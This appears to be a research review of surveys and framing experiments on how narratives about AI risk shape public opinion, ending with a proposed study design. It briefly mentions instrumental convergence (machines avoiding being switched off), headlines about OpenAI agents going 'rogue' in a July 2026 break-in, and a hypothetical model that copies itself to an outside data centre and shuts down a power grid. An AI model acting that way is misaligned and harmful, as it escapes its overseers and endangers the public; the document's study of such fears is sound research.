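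Experts are much more positive than the public about AI in general. Pew Research Center published a comparison of the two groups in April 2025. Of about 1,000 AI experts living in the United States who were interviewed in 2024, 47 percent were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, and 15 percent were more concerned than excited. Among American adults surveyed in August 2024, 11 percent were more excited and 51 percent more concerned. Sixty-four percent of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39 percent of the experts.

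Slovic's experts were also less worried than the public about nuclear power, but they had death counts to support their view, and AI experts do not. AI experts know more than the public about how the systems work, but many of them chose the field because they liked it, and earn their living from it. The affect heuristic would lead such people to underrate the danger, and could equally lead people who dislike AI companies to overrate it.

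People who build AI may also be unfamiliar with the arguments about losing control of it. In 2025 Severin Field published *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI professionals. About 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Those who knew least about such concepts were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may have made some researchers more worried, or those who were already worried may have looked for them. The sample is small, so the result is little more than a reason to ask what kind of expert is giving an opinion.

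These surveys were all done before July 2026, so they don't show what experts thought of the break-in. In November, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that their companies' internal models might be unsafe to release. These employees had seen systems that no outside researcher could test. But reporters found them through sources rather than by random sampling, so nobody knows what share of their colleagues would agree.

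## Experiments on whether these stories change minds

Framing experiments have a comparison group, which polls lack. Researchers randomly assign people to see different versions of a message, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, each group has about the same share of anxious people, Republicans and science fiction fans. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference.

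The Harvard survey of March 2026, in which the audience's median estimate of existential risk rose from 50 to 70 percent, had no comparison group. The rise also looks larger than it was because people chose their answers from wide bands. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the mean rose by only 6 points and that 54 of the 89 people who answered both times did not change their answer. Everyone heard the same talk, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from wanting to agree with the speaker, Nate Soares, after an hour in his company. Soares was also one of the study's two authors. A randomised version could have sent half the audience to a talk on another subject.

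Experiments can overstate or understate how much these stories change minds. Participants are usually paid to read a few paragraphs alone on a screen and answer within minutes. Any effect may be gone a week later, and few researchers check. Outside the laboratory, people also hear the other side. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) describes "framing contests", in which journalists, companies and users all promote their own ways of understanding AI. A story that meets no reply in an experiment may therefore look more persuasive than it is. But experiments can also miss the influence of stories people absorb over decades, such as the *Terminator* films, because participants read for only a few minutes.

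### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them, quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Their view rests on the distraction hypothesis, the claim that stories about AI escaping human control draw attention away from biased decisions, false information and lost jobs. O'Sullivan makes much the same criticism of prophecies of superintelligence.

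Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They published their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. Separate groups read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone similar across groups.

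In their first study, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans how likely AI was to cause various harms "or be capable of causing" them. They came to think that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be. In May they asked 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain about likelihood and impact separately. In June they asked another 4,800 Americans all three questions.

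Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. If the headlines had no effect, about three of the 69 tests would still pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance, so they also adjusted their p-values for the number of tests. An adjusted value below 0.05 is reasonably good evidence of an effect.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change due to extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
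| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
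| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made existential harm seem slightly more plausible. The average rating rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, as if 28 people in 100 had moved up one point and the rest had not changed.

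If the distraction hypothesis were right, the seven figures for present harms should be negative, but only one is. In May, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened, and the result only just missed the threshold. But the larger June study found a small change in the opposite direction, which could easily be due to chance. The February figures suggest that reading about one danger can make AI look more dangerous in general, as the affect heuristic would predict.

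Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though extinction would be far worse than a biased hiring program. People may not picture the harm a statement describes when they rate its impact.

Some people who worry about extinction treated the study as settling the argument. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

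The charge that talk of extinction distracts readers from AI's present harms has had a fair test and found little support, but critics can still maintain that it distracts institutions. A reader can rate two dangers highly at once, but a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on both containing superintelligence and investigating biased policing. *Attention on existential risk from AI* describes the dispute as being about resources as well as attention. Settling the question about resources would require counting hearings, grants and front pages over several years. Critics also say that talk of extinction suits technology companies. It could do so even if no readers were distracted, for example if officials regulated future models and left current products alone. That is plausible, but it needs its own evidence.

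### Warnings that make people want to act

People can find a warning believable and still do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for the warnings most likely to make Americans sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 people on 20 and 21 October 2025. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

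Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average score. They ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, and their best rank was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

The test only ranks the themes, because people had to choose between messages. Even the weakest theme might persuade some people if they saw it alone. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme, and one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. People who call a message compelling also may not act on it. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and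 often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weak effect of messages about existential risk to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and their lack of related personal experience. They think the poor grasp of exponential growth also weakens the effect of *AI 2027*. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI in this way. A simpler explanation is that most people think extinction is less likely than losing a job, as the participants in the Zurich experiments did.

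They are also campaigners who believe that AI could cause a catastrophe and want public pressure for regulation, so it was against their interest to find that their gravest warning persuades the fewest people. But they were already arguing for campaigns about jobs and children, and the result supports that strategy. None of the themes they tested was a rival country or a seizure of power, so the test doesn't show how persuasive a warning about either would be.

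### What one reading session can change

Many critics think that describing AI in human terms misleads the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by giving 718 Americans seven or eight pages that neutrally explained language models or recommendation systems. Some versions said nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while others said nobody understands the mechanisms behind the models. The wording made little or no difference to almost every opinion the researchers measured.

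Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from published articles about catastrophic risks, to check that a single session could change anyone's mind. These readers came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors, which express how many times more likely the data are if opinions changed than if they didn't, were about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. These figures measure the strength of the evidence that opinions changed, not the size of the change.

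The result was inconclusive for views on loss of human control, the opinion closest to the fear of escape. There was moderate evidence that the packet did not change views on whether AI would replace human workers, or on how responsible users and developers are for harm. The frightening articles seem to have lowered people's general opinion of AI more than they changed specific beliefs about it, which again fits the affect heuristic.

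The evidence on people's views of AI's effect on society is the most reliable, because they answered the same question before and after reading. For safety testing, Hou and colleagues asked different questions the second time and gave everyone the two sets in the same order, so some of the change could come from the questions. They also measured the Doomsday effect by comparing readers' answers with their own earlier ones, not with another group's. They report strong evidence that the packet led people to describe a chatbot in more human terms, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, and they call a similar figure weak elsewhere.

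In July 2026, many headlines said that OpenAI's agents had gone "rogue". The experiment suggests that the facts of the break-in probably affected readers more than the word "rogue" did, although nobody in the experiment read that word in a news report about a real attack.

Two informal tests suggest how much arguments about AI risk change minds and which kinds persuade most. In *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, on Scott Alexander's earlier blog Slate Star Codex, people who read essays on AI risk raised their concern by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, arguments about ordinary human activity getting out of hand raised estimates of doom more than arguments about dangerous new agents, and an appeal to expert opinion did worst. AI Impacts calls this test a "casual little survey", and participants found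 every argument only mildly compelling. Still, the ranking of arguments resembles Quinnipiac's finding that more Americans worry about people misusing AI than about AI acting by itself.

### Stories that name a rival

Experiments on rivals mostly concern weapons. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 39 percent of Americans supported developing autonomous AI weapons, rising to 53 percent if other countries developed them first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) compared this shift with how defence officials talk about the race with China. Gallup described the rival to everybody, so some people may have changed their answer because the second question invited them to.

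*AI on the Battlefield?* reports an experiment with 2,500 Americans. Those who learned that rivals were already developing lethal autonomous weapons became more supportive of such weapons, as did those who learned that allies were. The researchers conclude that concern for security can override people's objections to the weapons. That explains the effect of rivals better than the effect of allies, whose weapons should make Americans feel safer. News that any other country is building a weapon may also make it seem normal, or make people afraid of being left behind. The information about competitors did not reduce support for international limits on military AI.

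An older dispute between two political scientists shows how much the results depend on which stories researchers choose. Michael Horowitz found that Americans objected less to autonomous weapons when he told them that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Charli Carpenter replied in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that he had tested only arguments for the weapons. No group had read about weapons that killed civilians or "turned on their masters". Horowitz answered in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that he had set out to show how opposition depends on context, which is a standard use of such experiments. He was right about the method, but Carpenter's point matters more here, because an experiment that describes the military advantages and omits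 the loss of control can show only that the advantages appeal to people.

Later researchers have partly filled the gap. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about the risk affected support in similar ways across the countries, while the enemy's identity had no significant effect. However, hitting the wrong target is a malfunction, a milder failure than escaping control, and the enemy in the story wasn't racing to build the same weapon.

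GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the experiment that comes closest to comparing a story about a rival with a story about catastrophe, though it is several years old. Americans read one of three short articles or none. One article quoted a security official saying that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the danger that an AI arms race could end in a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of everyone.

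Only the article with Musk's warning clearly changed opinions. It led to a 27 percent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The article about staying ahead had little effect, which seems to contradict *AI on the Battlefield?*. The effect was probably small because every participant, including those who read no article, had already learned that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning", so the article repeated a narrative the comparison group had also heard. It is unclear why Hawking's warning did not have a similar effect to Musk's, since both warned of war.

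These experiments suggest that naming a rival can increase support for a weapon, while describing a disaster can reduce it. The extinction headlines and the Doomsday packet mainly changed how dangerous AI seemed. These results don't show that stories about rivals are more powerful, because a point on a scale of danger is not comparable with a point of support for a weapon. The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues is another reason for caution, because people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more willing to see armies use it.

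Mentioning a rival doesn't always persuade people either. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters preferred stricter AI rules even at the risk of losing the lead to China. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) found similar levels of concern about Chinese leadership in AI among people who knew a lot about AI and people who knew little. RAND concludes that people are worried more about China than about AI. If so, an experiment needs to separate the effect of the word "China" from the effect of describing a theft.

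### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have randomly given people either a story about rivals seizing AI power or one about AI escaping control, and then compared what they wanted done. It is therefore unknown which fear changes opinion more, or whether the two lead people to support different policies, as the logic of each would suggest.

Such a test would not be hard to build. Four groups could read stories of equal length about the same frontier lab. In the capture story, foreign spies copy the lab's newest model and use it to shut down a power grid. In the escape story, the model copies itself to an outside data centre and shuts down the same grid without being ordered to. In the third story, spies steal the model and then lose control of it, and in the fourth, the lab has an uneventful year. Half of the spy stories would name China and half an invented country,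 to show how much of their effect comes from naming China.

*The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on whether personal stories make distant policy risks feel closer, is a useful model. It gave a comparison group a similar task without the story and checked that participants had understood what they read. It planned for 300 people per group, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. But the effects of two frightening stories will probably differ less from each other than from the effect of a dull one. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, a study would need about 1,570 people per group, or nearly 6,300 in all. That is more people than in the largest of the Zurich studies but fewer than in all three combined.

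The most important questions would be about policy and should require a choice, such as whether a lab should let outside testers examine a new model for three months or use it at once and keep it secret. If both stories made people equally keen on delay, that would suggest readers were reacting to general dread rather than the particular danger. The researchers should then ask everyone again a month later. They should also repeat the test in China, with American spies in the story, and with legislators' staff, whose opinions are more likely to affect a decision.
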